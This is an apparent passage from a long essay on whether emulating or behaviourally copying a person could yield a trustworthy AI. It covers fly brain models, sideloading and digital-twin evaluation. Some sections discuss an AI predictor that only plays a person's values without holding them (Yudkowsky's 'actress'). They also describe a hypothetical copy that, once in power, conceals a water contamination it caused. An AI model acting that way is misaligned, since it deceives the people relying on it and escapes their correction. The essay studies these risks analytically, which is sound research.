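Here $v_i$ is the voltage of neuron $i$, $V_{\text{rest}}$ is its resting level of −52 millivolts, $g_i$ is its current input, and $T$ is a time constant of 20 milliseconds. When another neuron fires, $g_i$ jumps by an amount proportional to the number of synapses between the two, upwards if that neuron is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory, and then fades within milliseconds. If $v_i$ reaches −45 millivolts, neuron $i$ fires and drops back to rest. Shiu and colleagues didn't train the model. They took all the constants from earlier work except the effect of a single synapse, which they set to 0.275 millivolts everywhere in the brain.

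They then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis, the tube a fly eats with. MN9 fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one run out of 100, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring. In the model, a little-understood group of taste neurons suppressed feeding, although earlier researchers had thought these neurons attracted flies to food. When Shiu and colleagues activated them with light in living flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar. Experiments confirmed 91% of the 164 predictions the team could test.

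Some of the model's mistakes may come from what it leaves out. One cell type, called Usnea, matters a lot for feeding in real flies but did little in the model, which has no neuropeptides (small signalling molecules that can act far from the neuron that releases them). When Shiu and colleagues blocked a gene that cells need to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as they do when Usnea is silenced. The model's neurons also stay silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect, whereas in a living brain it might change a great deal.

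The model also lacks hunger, the closest thing a fly has to wanting food. In a living fly, hunger mainly changes how strongly the sugar-sensing neurons respond, but in the model the experimenters choose how fast those neurons fire.

### The virtual fly and its 95%

In March 2026 Eon Systems connected this brain model to a simulated body, and Andregg announced the result as an uploaded fly. In the video, the fly follows a taste towards some banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more careful. Brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds, but controllers trained to imitate real flies produce the walking. The brain model only steers these controllers, through a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. Eon's staff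 chose by hand how strongly each signal affects the body. A model of the visual system also feeds into the brain, but the company calls its activity "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

Eon Systems compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The comparison seems fair, although here the simulated body also controls a good deal of its own movement.

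According to the announcement, as reposted by Human Progress, the brain model predicted "motor behavior at 95% accuracy". That figure concerns the brain model before it had a body, though Futurism reported it as if it described the simulated fly. It most likely comes from an experiment in which Shiu and colleagues switched on 106 types of neuron one at a time and checked whether the proboscis lifted. The model predicted that 11 types would lift it, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 wouldn't, and 91 didn't. It was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%.

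But only 14 of the 106 types lifted the proboscis, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. Without this experiment, the model's remaining predictions were 84% accurate, which is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number. None of these figures measures how closely a simulated fly behaves like a real one, let alone like the particular fly whose brain was scanned.

Outsiders couldn't immediately check the new part, the link between brain and body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had not released this link and that the code it had published was based on the 2024 paper. Shiu now works at Eon and helped write the 2025 report on the field. The report's online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), discloses that he owns equity in the company.

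Six months later, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. The map has more than 166,000 neurons, according to HHMI Janelia, the research campus that made it with Google, and roughly 125 million connections, according to Leong's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (2026). Modellers who include the nerve cord can follow a signal from the brain much closer to the muscles, whereas Eon had to choose the link by hand.

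Programmers soon used the map to play video games. Gizmodo (2026) describes a version of Doom in which each frame stimulates sensory neurons, the brain's activity works the controls, and taking damage stimulates two dopamine cells. In another demonstration, Mario jumps around and keeps bumping into walls. Mineault examined how such projects work and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose source he could find don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that plays Beat Saber, a rhythm game, has learned a single track and barely uses what it sees. Other programmers trained a flexible controller on top of the fly's connectome or used training to adjust the network itself, and he thinks the connectome is irrelevant in those cases.

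Mineault also mentions that fly brains are wired much alike, and that wiring explains more of a fly's behavior than a mammal's, because the mammalian cortex depends heavily on learning. A model can therefore capture a lot about flies in general without capturing anything that one fly learned. This should make the laboratory cautious about its plans for Ana, because most of what it wants from her is what she learned.

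### A copy that can't learn, and one that learns wrongly

Under the 2025 report's definition, a minimal emulation needs nearly all the neurons, accurate wiring, a variety of cell types, and signals at realistic speeds, but it doesn't need connections that change. In his own essay, Schons says any viable emulation also needs changing connections, hormones, and some cells that aren't neurons. He says no existing model has everything on his list.

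Suppose the laboratory runs Ana with her connections frozen as they were at the scan. Activity circulating in her brain can hold a sentence in mind, so she might chat convincingly for a few seconds or minutes, but she couldn't form a lasting memory of the conversation or learn a new colleague's name. She might not even manage the chat, since some synapses normally strengthen and weaken within a second, and thinking may depend on those changes.

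Freezing stops lasting value drift, so an operator worried about drift might choose it. But a frozen Ana could never change her mind about meat or anything else, and the laboratory would have to keep restarting her from the same moment.

To copy how a brain learns, the laboratory needs its update rules, the processes by which experience changes the brain's connections. Researchers know a good deal about how neurons pass signals over milliseconds, but much less about how a synapse changes over a day or a month. The imaging that shows a synapse in full detail destroys it, so researchers can't image it again a week later to see how it changed. They can measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but conditions there are very different from those in a living person's brain. The rules also seem to depend on gene activity, sleep and stress, and the effects of some drugs on personality suggest that small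 chemical changes may alter them.

A small error could matter a great deal because it accumulates. Suppose that certain connections make Ana uneasy when she hides something, and that the emulation's rules let them weaken by 0.1% a day more than her own brain would. Nobody could tell the difference on the first day, but the connections would be about 31% weaker than they should be after a year, and about 97% weaker after ten years. An emulation that ran much faster than a brain could reach that point within days. It would have started as Ana, with her memories and her opinion about the lead readings, and become someone who doesn't mind keeping quiet.

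The numbers are invented. Living brains also have processes that push activity back towards a normal range, and these might cancel such an error if the engineers copied them too. People remain recognisable through bad sleep, ageing and years of medication, so slightly wrong rules needn't be a disaster, but nobody knows how large an error would be too large. A copy with this fault could give all of Ana's present verdicts and still fail the test of reaching the same verdicts as she would after reflection.

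### When machine learning fills the gaps

Engineers who use training to make up for biology they can't measure have to decide when the emulation works. They can quickly test whether it speaks in sentences, remembers a list or solves a chemistry problem, but they have no comparable test for whether it cares about a stranger's drinking water. Training will therefore favour ability. Each gap they fill this way makes the copy more capable and adds a part that didn't come from Ana.

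Training the model to imitate Ana directly would help, but probably not enough, because we can learn little about how experience changes her from what she does in half a minute.

Training can produce lifelike behavior even with the wrong brain. In one experiment, researchers connected a simulation of a roundworm's nervous system to a simulated fly body with 42 actuators in its legs, and trained the combination to imitate real flies. It learned to walk realistically, even though worms have no legs. The experiment did not test values, but it suggests that lifelike movement is weak evidence that a brain has been copied correctly. A lifelike conversation with Ana's emulation would deserve some suspicion for the same reason.

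The fly's visual system gives a more hopeful example. Eon Systems uses a published model of 64 types of visual cell, built by combining the real wiring with training on a visual task. The model predicted activity across the fly's motion-detecting system, and The Transmitter describes a simulated fly optic lobe that accurately predicts which neurons respond to different sights. So training can recover real biology when the wiring is right and researchers know what the circuit is for. Motion detection is easy to describe, but nobody can describe in similar detail what the circuits that made Ana publish the lead readings are for, and a description that detailed might make copying her unnecessary.

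Machine learning is also less worrying when engineers fit the models to measurements of real neurons instead of to useful performance. Zanichelli and colleagues propose something closer to this when they suggest learning the link between structure and function in small animals. The missing parts would then at least resemble biology, though not necessarily Ana's.

### Drives, feelings and the body

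The gaps probably won't be spread evenly across the brain. The cortex, the outer layer that supports much of language and planning, is relatively uniform, so a good model of one patch may largely work for another. Deeper regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many small, distinct groups of cells that help produce hunger, fear and attachment. The largest densely mapped pieces of both mouse and human brain come from the cortex. Testing whether an emulation can solve a problem is also easier than testing whether it gets angry at the right moments.

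A laboratory could therefore have a working cortex well before it had the rest of the brain, and might be tempted to stop there. That partial copy could know everything Ana knows about lead poisoning and describe her outrage accurately without feeling moved to act on it. It would lack much of what made a person seem a safer starting point than a system built from scratch.

The deeper systems may be similar enough in most people that a generic version would work, and Ana's particular loyalties may be stored in her cortex. But the generic version would have to connect to her cortex in the right places. Nobody has tried this, and a mistake might attach her fear to the wrong things.

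Some of what motivates Ana comes from outside her brain, through hormones, blood sugar, an empty stomach or a racing heart. Eon Systems lists hunger, arousal and mating state among the things that change how a living fly responds to the same stimulus, and says that its model largely lacks internal state and hormonal changes. Leaving hunger and tiredness out of a human emulation could change how Ana behaves, even if it might look like an improvement. Tiredness may be part of why she eventually drops an argument, and part of her fear for her son is physical, such as a racing heart. Without any equivalent of that physical reaction, the emulation might still say she was frightened for him but take more risks with his life.

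Ana cares about some things that need a body. If she wants to swim in the river herself, an emulation without a body might go on wanting it forever, or it might lose the desire after a few years, and that loss would be value drift caused by the hardware. A bolder argument is that the body has values of its own, because it keeps temperature and blood pressure steady and fights infections without the brain knowing how, and a copy of the brain would lose all of that. This stretches the word "values", since Ana has never cared about the acidity of her blood for its own sake.

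People paralysed from the neck down keep their friends, principles and grudges, so values can survive the loss of much bodily sensation. But these people still have hormones, digestion and a heartbeat. Nobody knows how much of this a simulated body would have to reproduce for a copied person to keep their values.

### How much detail might be enough

A defender of emulation could fairly reply that most of the missing biology may not matter. A brain processes information, and its cells may matter only for the signals they pass on and the changes they store. We can predict what a pocket calculator will display without simulating its atoms. Living brains can also keep working after a lot of damage, and some patients can still think and talk after losing large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery.

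The fly results support the reply. Shiu and colleagues left the shape of every neuron and most of its chemistry out of their model, and most of their predictions were still right. The Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* describes another model built from the connectome, which identified ten types of neuron likely to coordinate grooming. The model predicted that activating one inhibitory type would make a fly stop grooming, and in experiments the flies stopped almost immediately.

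This is good evidence about what a brain does in the next few seconds, but weaker evidence about Ana, because a fly's feeding and grooming circuits vary little between individuals and neither model had to learn anything. A brain could easily tolerate a rough approximation of its moment-to-moment signals and still depend on fine chemical details for how it changes. Some drugs alter personality without making people incoherent, which suggests this but doesn't prove it.

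Zanichelli and colleagues think experiments have to settle which details matter. They propose collecting activity, wiring and molecular data from the same small animals and finding out which of these a faithful model needs. Such a study would be more relevant to copying people if it tested learning. Researchers could teach flies to avoid a smell, scan them, and see whether the emulations avoid it too. They could then teach the emulations something new and compare them with living flies given the same training. The second test wouldn't work on Shiu and colleagues' model, because its connections never change.

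## Copying a person from records and behaviour

If nobody can scan Ana, the laboratory can still use her emails and notebooks and ask her questions. People already build behavioural copies from material like this. The simplest way is to give an existing language model a long description of the person and tell it to play her. A more ambitious plan is to change the model itself by training it on the same person day after day. The most ambitious is to train a new network from scratch to predict what one person does, with the help of recordings of her brain.

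### A book-length description

In Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, a man who expects to die has a programmer build a model of him to help raise his son. When the man tests it for the last time, the model flies into a rage, and he has it shut down. Egan called this way of copying a person "sideloading". *Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) describes how to do it with a commercial language model, and Turchin tried it on himself.

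They sort facts about a person by how well they predict behaviour. Core facts, such as age, native language and closest friends, affect what the person does every day. These go into the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. Long-term memories, such as the name of a school literature teacher, go into a separate file that the software searches when a question calls for them. Historical facts are true things the person has forgotten, and they are useful only as a source of more core facts and memories. The sorting matters because the model takes everything in the prompt into account at once, so a stray memory among the core facts will keep coming up in conversation. Turchin's core file was about 300,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and his memories took up another 800,000, mostly from fifteen years of diaries.

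About thirty general rules specify how the model should use the files and how it should write out the person's thoughts and surroundings as well as their words. The person then corrects the copy, adding facts when it gets a fact wrong, and examples or a rule such as "be less rude" when it gets their manner wrong. After about a month, Turchin judged that his copy got 70% of the facts and 20% of his manner right, and had almost none of his originality.

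None of these scores measures what he would choose if he had to give something up. He also did the judging himself, and he warns that somebody who talks to their copy for long enough may start to talk like it. If Ana picked up her copy's habits, the two would agree more often even though the copy had not improved.

Turchin also found that extreme events obscure a copy's personality. A copy that believes it has been resurrected responds with science fiction clichés, so he prefers to tell it that it is a normal day and a friend is calling. That works for a chatbot, but Ana's laboratory wants to put her copy in a situation far stranger than a phone call.

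### Igor Kiriluk's four thousand pages

In January 2026, members of Moscow's transhumanist scene, who hope that technology will defeat ageing and death, began to reconstruct Igor Kiriluk, a scientist and fellow member who had died suddenly in September 2022. They had 2,000 pages of his private messages and 1,300 pages of scientific publications, and his mother added memories, recordings and photographs. The file came to about 4,000 pages, or 3 million tokens. Kiriluk never kept a diary, so it contains few of the thoughts he kept to himself.

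Most earlier sideloads only responded to questions, but this one is an agent, so it also acts without being asked. Its builder told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to play Kiriluk, and let it design most of the software. According to Claude Code's overview, each reply goes through about 25 steps. The program loads a list of current facts and its memories of past conversations, then up to a million of the file's 3 million tokens. Other steps add bodily complaints and a mood, and determine whether it answers willingly. One language model plans the reply, a second writes it, and the first edits the result. Used alone, the first model wrote too cleanly to sound like Kiriluk, and the second drifted out of character. Every half hour the program restarts itself and selects its next action. In its first 22 days it wrote nine articles.

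The program produces much of this inner life by picking sensations and states of mind at random from weighted lists. It also blocks each one from recurring too soon. After mentioning blood sugar, for instance, it can't do so again for 25 replies. This makes the conversation less repetitive, but it doesn't show what motivated Kiriluk.

Kiriluk's closest friend thought the copy captured his style, slang and interests very well. But its builder says it often forgets things, keeps returning to Kiriluk's unfinished doctorate, and needs someone to correct its errors by hand every day. The living Kiriluk might have been just as preoccupied with the doctorate, or he might have finished it and moved on.

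An early fault shows how hard it is to update a copy made from a fixed file. When people told the copy that an article had come out months ago, it agreed, but in later conversations it went back to planning to finish it. The list of current facts now overrides the file. The program revises this list after every conversation and gives extra weight to six people it treats as trustworthy. This is a sensible way to correct a publication date, but if it were applied to Kiriluk's opinions, his friends' idea of him would slowly replace the record without him there to object.

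### Training on one person

A longer prompt might not fix these faults, because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern argues that examples in a prompt mostly help a model recognise which problem it is facing, out of those it has already learned to solve. If nothing in its training prepared it for somebody like Ana, adding more of her emails won't help much.

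Gwern proposes to keep changing the weights instead. The model would train on each new message, correction and answer as it arrived, with a little older material mixed in so that it didn't lose its other abilities. He thinks ordinary training of this kind falls short because the model memorises. It learns a sentence in one form, and if a later question doesn't match that form, it answers as it would have before. It might learn that Ana once wrote "I can't sign this report" without becoming any more reluctant to sign the next one. So Gwern would have the model write paraphrases, questions and commentary about everything in the record, and train on those too.

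Gwern would also train several slightly different copies and ask the original person a question when they disagreed. He borrows from DAgger, a method in which a learner acts and an expert then says what she would have done in the situations the learner reached. This matters because one small mistake can put an imitator in a situation the expert never faced, where a record of her behaviour doesn't show what to do. With frequent corrections, mathematicians can put limits on how much worse than the expert the learner will do.

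Gwern thinks the main differences between people in personality and moral values might fit into kilobits of information, about as much as a short email, if researchers found the right way to encode them. With such an encoding, he thinks a few hundred well-chosen questions could be more useful than millions of words of old chat.

His definition of a person suits Ana's laboratory. He identifies people with their values, preferences, personality and beliefs, not their memories or brain, so a copy that loses the values has failed, whatever it remembers. But his standard for value drift is looser than the laboratory's. He wants drift to be slow and subtle enough not to matter within one human lifetime, and he accepts that a guardian angel probably couldn't oversee superintelligent systems that work for thousands of subjective years. In summer 2026 he was exploring a first prototype on himself,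 using more text than most people could supply: about a gigabyte, including more than a million of his own chat messages.

### Two Anas who fit the same record

All of these methods judge a copy by whether it matches things the person has said and done. In the standard form of training by imitation, engineers adjust the model to make this number as small as possible:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(a_i \mid s_i)$$

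Here $s_i$ is a situation in the record, $a_i$ is what Ana did in it, and $p(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability the model gave to that action. The score depends only on recorded situations, so two models can have the same score and behave differently in every other situation.

Two models could fit all of Ana's records and still have different values. Candid Ana publishes bad results because she thinks people have a right to know what is in their water, while Defiant Ana publishes them because she can't stand a superior overruling her judgement. Both would have published the lead readings, lost the promotion and written the same furious email to the head of the department. The records can't show which model is right because Ana has had a boss for her whole working life, so they include no case where she had no superior to defy.

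Now the laboratory puts each of them in charge of the city's water system, and a treatment process she designed turns out to leach lead into the water on a few streets. Candid Ana publishes the readings. Defiant Ana keeps quiet, because she no longer has anyone to defy and trusts her own judgement that she can fix the pipes before anyone is hurt.

Ten more years of emails to the same managers wouldn't distinguish the two. The laboratory could ask Ana what she would do, and she would surely say that she'd publish. But both models would learn to predict that *answer*, and it is weak evidence of how she would use power she has never had, since she may not know which of the two she is. Gwern's questions have the same limit, because Ana can correct the copy only as well as she can predict herself.

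A faithful emulation would avoid this difficulty because it would carry Ana's motive into the new job, whatever that motive is, without anyone having to identify it first. A behavioural copy has that advantage only if training happens to produce something that works like Ana on the inside.

Ana is a human being, not an arbitrary mathematical function, so a model trained on a lot of writing about people can rule out most of the absurd minds that would fit her emails. If Gwern is right about the kilobits, the model may not need many clues to narrow down the rest. Knowledge of people in general probably rules out the Ana who publishes lead readings only on Tuesdays. It is less help in telling Candid Ana from Defiant Ana, because both are ordinary kinds of people.

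### The alien actress

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks that training a system to predict people well is unlikely to produce something that thinks like them. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he points out that predicting what somebody will say can be much harder than being the person who says it. If Ana makes up some nonsense words, she can say whatever comes into her head, but a system that predicts her has to work out which words she'll say. Likewise, she can make an arithmetic mistake without any effort, but a system needs to understand her very well to foresee which mistake she'll make. If it then imitates her, it will reproduce her mistakes without being prone to them itself.

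Wyeth, who accepts this argument in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, explains it in terms of the computation required. Suppose engineers had a perfect program for Ana that, like her, didn't always say the same thing. Running it once would produce something she might say. But training needs the probability of her next word given everything she has said so far. One crude way to estimate it is to run the program many times, keep only the runs that match her words up to that point, and count what comes next. If each word had a one-in-ten chance, only one run in $10^{20}$ would match a sentence of twenty words. A practical predictor needs shortcuts, and a system that was good at finding them could be far more capable than Ana and organised quite differently.

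Yudkowsky calls such a system an actress. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar. She wouldn't get drunk herself, because that would make her worse at predicting. By the same reasoning, a system could play a woman who cares about clean water without caring about it. Wyeth thinks it is unclear whether the system would also have goals of its own.

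The drunkenness comparison may prove too much. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue about the argument, one character asks why it wouldn't also show that a system can predict the answers to arithmetic problems without doing arithmetic. Sometimes the only good way to predict the result of a process is to carry it out. Nobody knows whether a system would need to share Ana's concern for strangers to predict how she acts on it.

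Yudkowsky shows that the reward for better prediction doesn't stop at human ability, but commenters on his post object that this doesn't mean a system trained on a harder task must think in an unhuman way. A real network may also stay far from perfect prediction. The supplement's argument relies heavily on the difference between being one person and predicting many, such as the drunks in the bar. That difference describes today's language models well but applies less to a network that only ever has to predict Ana, though the nonsense words would still be a problem for that network.

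### Brain data that goes out of date

Wyeth plans to make Ana so predictable that simulating her becomes the best way to predict her. If the learner's information completely determined what Ana did next, acting like her and predicting her would be the same task, since one run of a correct simulation would show what she would do. Ana would therefore wear sensors while she worked, and the learner would receive recordings of her brain and body along with a description of her situation.

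Candid Ana and Defiant Ana send the same email, but Candid Ana is worried about the people who drink the water, while Defiant Ana is angry with her boss. Good enough recordings might let us distinguish the worry from the anger, which we can't do from the email alone.

The recordings could also let the learner predict Ana's actions without learning how she decides on them, because a recording from just before she presses a key may already contain her decision. Wyeth would therefore use increasingly outdated recordings as training went on. To use invented intervals, the learner might at first get recordings from a tenth of a second before Ana acted, then from ten seconds before, then from an hour before. It would have to fill in a longer stretch of her thinking each time, and Wyeth hopes it would do this by reproducing the thinking. In the end, the simulation should run without any recordings.

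He insists that the learner must start from scratch. A large language model already has abilities that Ana lacks and its own ways of predicting people, so training it further on her might only teach it to play her as another role. He warns that a copy made this way is unlikely to behave properly in new situations, and that one made by prompting will do worse. A network that starts from scratch probably won't be much smarter than a human at first, even if the other precautions fail. The drawback is that it has to learn everything, including how to read, from Ana's record alone.

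Nobody has tested Wyeth's plan, and it could fail at several points. As the recordings get older, they determine less of what Ana does, so predicting her becomes hard again and the actress may return. The plan works only if the learner keeps the simulation it built while the task was easy. That seems possible, but neither theory nor experiment shows that it would happen.

The recordings may also be too poor. Since single-neuron recordings cover so little of a living person's brain, the laboratory would probably have to use coarser scans, which carry little information about character. *Guardian Angels* estimates that scientists might need hundreds of thousands or even millions of brain scans to measure broad personality traits as well as a paper questionnaire does.

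Wyeth himself later named a different problem as the biggest obstacle. If Ana looks up because the phone rings, and the learner's data doesn't include the phone, the learner has to predict the call. That requires a model of the world as well as of Ana, which again favours a powerful general predictor. So everything outside Ana that affects her has to be in the data, and Wyeth says this will take a very carefully constructed environment. An environment that simple is unlikely to include pressure from a department that wants to bury her lead readings, so tighter control means the data will capture less of the behaviour that made her worth copying.

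One commenter raises the more general objection that machine learning systems have a long history of failing in situations unlike their training. Wyeth answers that researchers are making progress on this and that it is at least an ordinary technical problem. He also concedes that the copy would have to keep learning as a person does, and that he doesn't yet have the theory for it.

### When the record has no answer

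Until Wyeth's plan works, behavioural copies will run on language models that companies trained for other purposes. When Ana's record doesn't cover a case, the model still produces an answer, and much of that answer must come from what the model learned before it was given her record.

Turchin and Sitelew found that the copy of Turchin was more aggressive and vulgar than he is and invented crude memories, apparently because the model relied on a stereotype of men of his age and nationality. On hard questions, it dropped the character and answered as a helpful AI assistant. Safety filters also blocked talk about sex, violence and politics, which take up a good part of most people's thinking.

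Research on larger groups supports this. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) examines copies of survey respondents made by language models. It attributes the copies' political slant and excessive rationality mainly to the underlying model, and concludes that the model supplies part of their values. *Who are you?* (2026) says that a model can match a population without matching the individual. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reviews an experiment in which copies given a person's full record predicted that person's answers hardly better than a model given no information about them. It also cites a finding that bias grows when language models write more of a person's description. That finding is a reason to worry about Kiriluk's copy, whose file includes machine-written summaries of 889 chats, and about Gwern's plan to train on a model's own commentary.

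Developers also add values on purpose. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that safety training makes language models less convincing when they play villains or morally ambiguous characters. Ana holds grudges, eats ham even though she thinks it's wrong, and might do something unforgivable for her son. If safety training removed these traits from her copy, the copy would be more pleasant to be around but would predict her behaviour less accurately.

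The city might prefer that copy. If the developer's values are decent and Ana's are doubtful, perhaps the developer's should fill the gaps. But then Ana would contribute mostly her voice and life story, and the city's safety would depend on how well the developer had aligned its model. Copying a person was supposed to avoid that problem.

It would also be hard to notice. Most companies train their chatbots to be honest and to care about public health, so a chatbot told to play almost any water tester might well publish the lead readings. The copy would then pass the most important test in Ana's record, and the laboratory would not know whether it had copied anything from her.

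Gwern proposes starting with a model that has no fixed assistant personality, keeping out the developer's rules, and asking the original person about anything uncertain. But that model still has habits from all the text it was trained on. Even Wyeth's learner, which isn't trained on any text, would have to fill gaps in the data about Ana, and the tendencies of its training algorithm aren't her values either.

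Asking Ana is the best of these remedies while she is alive and the copy is slow. Gwern thinks his copies could act without asking more than 99% of the time, and wants them to put only a few hard questions a day to the original. If a copy made a million decisions a day and asked about one in a hundred, Ana would have ten thousand questions to answer each day. If it ran a thousand times faster than she does, an hour of her careful thought would feel to it like six weeks of waiting. Its operators would be under constant pressure to let it guess instead of asking her.

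## Testing whether the copy has the person's values

The laboratory should find out how often the copy correctly guesses what Ana wants before relying on its guesses. A sensible plan is to record Ana's answers twice, give the copy cases it hasn't seen, ask people who know her to compare her answers with the copy's, and repeat everything after the copy has lived for a while. Researchers have tried parts of this plan on behavioural copies made with language models, but no emulated person exists to test.

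### Asking Ana twice

Ana doesn't always agree with herself. If someone asks her whether to publish a lead reading that is probably a laboratory error, she might say yes today and no in two weeks. Nobody should expect a copy to match her better than she matches herself. So the researchers record her answers, wait, and ask again without showing her the first set. They can then calculate the copy's normalized accuracy:

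$$\text{normalized accuracy} = \frac{\text{copy's agreement with Ana}}{\text{Ana's agreement with her own earlier answers}}$$

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, calculated this for 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. Park and colleagues then put the transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. The participants answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. On average they repeated 81.25% of their answers, and the model matched 68.85%:

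$$\frac{68.85}{81.25} \approx 0.85$$

The model got almost a third of the answers wrong, so its score of 0.85 is not the share of answers it got right. Random guessing would have scored about 0.33, and a model that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71. The model based on the interview closed about half of the gap between 0.71 and the person's own score.

A copy could get a perfect score and still lack values that matter to the person. Suppose Ana gives the same answer twice to 80 of 100 questions and the copy also matches 80 of her answers, so its normalized accuracy is 1. Ana may have changed her answers only on questions she doesn't care about, while the copy's 20 mismatches include every question about hiding a bad result. The laboratory should report a separate score for the questions Ana answered the same way twice, and she should mark the questions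 that matter most to her before anyone sees the copy's answers.

The length of the wait also affects the copy's score, so a laboratory could inflate the score by waiting longer. People usually agree with themselves less after two years than after two weeks, which makes the bottom of the fraction smaller and the score higher.

### What newer studies found

Researchers now often call a behavioural copy of a survey respondent a "digital twin". In the largest test so far, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 studies at Columbia University with 1,784 people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and preferences. They made each person's twin by giving those answers to a language model, then asked the person and the twin the same new questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how people felt about hiring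 algorithms and whether they would share misinformation.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here means how close the twin's answer is to the person's on the answer scale. If the person chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chooses 6, the twin scores 0.83. Adding hundreds of personal answers to facts such as age, income and political party made the twins almost no more accurate. The correlation is high if people who give higher answers than others have twins who do the same. The personal answers improved the correlation more than the accuracy, but a correlation of 0.2 is still only about as strong as the link between height and intelligence.

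Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations in 2024, partly because they calculated each one across a single person's answers to many questions. Nearly everyone objects more to poisoning a river than to jaywalking, so a model can do well on that measure by predicting how people in general would answer. Ana's laboratory is testing only one person, so it would have to recruit others to correlate across people. It could put the same questions to fifty other water testers and check whether the copy's answers are closer to Ana's than to theirs.

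Peng and colleagues found weaker correlations between the twins' answers and the humans' on political questions and on questions where one answer looks more respectable than the others, which are the kinds that matter most here. The twins seemed to favor the respectable answer. On average, their answers also showed more trust in other people than the humans' answers did, and more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. DAPLab, a Columbia research group that worked on the study, describes a "blue-shift", in which richer descriptions of a person produce more progressive answers.

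Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested twins of people from the same pool. One question was about omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than harm from doing nothing. It described a risky vaccine, which about 45% of people typically refuse. The twins refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time, depending on which of five models they were made with. So most of the people who refused had twins who disagreed with them about a moral choice.

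Some of these faults may be temporary. In 2026 Park and colleagues reran their simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and gave it each person's survey answers as well as the interview, leaving out the answers it had to predict. In a test on 200 participants, the simulations' answers matched their own person's 73% of the time and a generic simulation's 64% of the time, while people matched their own answers 80% of the time when asked again. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, had found that twins were closer to the generic model than to their humans. The political slant also almost disappeared in the rerun.

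This is real progress, but the test was easier in one way. The model predicted a person's survey answers after seeing their other answers to the same survey, whereas Peng and colleagues asked about new situations. They also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the average correlation never exceeded 0.232. It may also be relevant that Park and two co-workers later founded Simile, which develops simulations of human behaviour, although they had already designed the study and collected the data.

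### Cases the copy hasn't seen

The laboratory needs held-out cases, which nobody used to make or adjust the copy. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) has a good design for this. It uses data from 132 people who each made 40 choices about which patient should get a kidney. The model receives 20 of a person's choices and predicts the other 20. Two much simpler programs, one a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no rules), learn from the same 20 choices. If a few rules predict Ana's choices as well as her copy does, the copy's score is not evidence that it cares about anything.

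The cases also have to be new to the underlying model. For example, many people stick with whatever option somebody has already selected for them. Peng and colleagues' twins showed this habit strongly in a famous experiment but not in a new test of the same habit, probably because the model's training data described the famous one. The newspaper may have printed Ana's lead readings, so the laboratory should invent cases and keep them private.

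Some of the cases should require Ana to give something up. Park and colleagues had participants play games for real money, in which they decided, for example, how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21 on average. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28. The new simulations that used interviews, surveys or both had errors of 0.28 or 0.29, so detailed information about each person did not improve the predictions. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. The games involve small sums and strangers, so they measure only a narrow part of anyone's values, but the results are a good reason not to rely on what Ana's copy *says* about honesty.

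The wording of a case can change the answer too. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) presents language models with crimes committed by people at varying degrees of closeness. When one model was asked what was right, its answer was that personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the duty to act, but when it was asked what people would do, it predicted hesitation and silence. If Ana's son had stolen a car, her copy might say that the law should be upheld, correctly predict that Ana would keep quiet, and then do something else when the decision was its own. The researchers should test all three but give the most weight to what the copy does.

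### Asking the people who know her

Ana's friends may notice things that no questionnaire covers. The researchers could show a friend two answers to a new case, one from Ana and one from the copy, and ask which is Ana's. If they repeat this with 100 cases, a friend who is only guessing has less than a 3% chance of getting 60 or more right.

Leaving the answers in their original style would invalidate this test, because friends may judge the copy by how it talks. Igor Kiriluk's closest friend was impressed by his copy's slang and interests, which show little about what it would do with power. So somebody should first rewrite Ana's and the copy's answers in the same plain style, keeping only the decision and the reasons for it. The researchers should also include answers from a generic chatbot that knows only Ana's age and job. If her friends can't tell those from Ana's either, their failure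 to spot the copy isn't evidence that it has her values.

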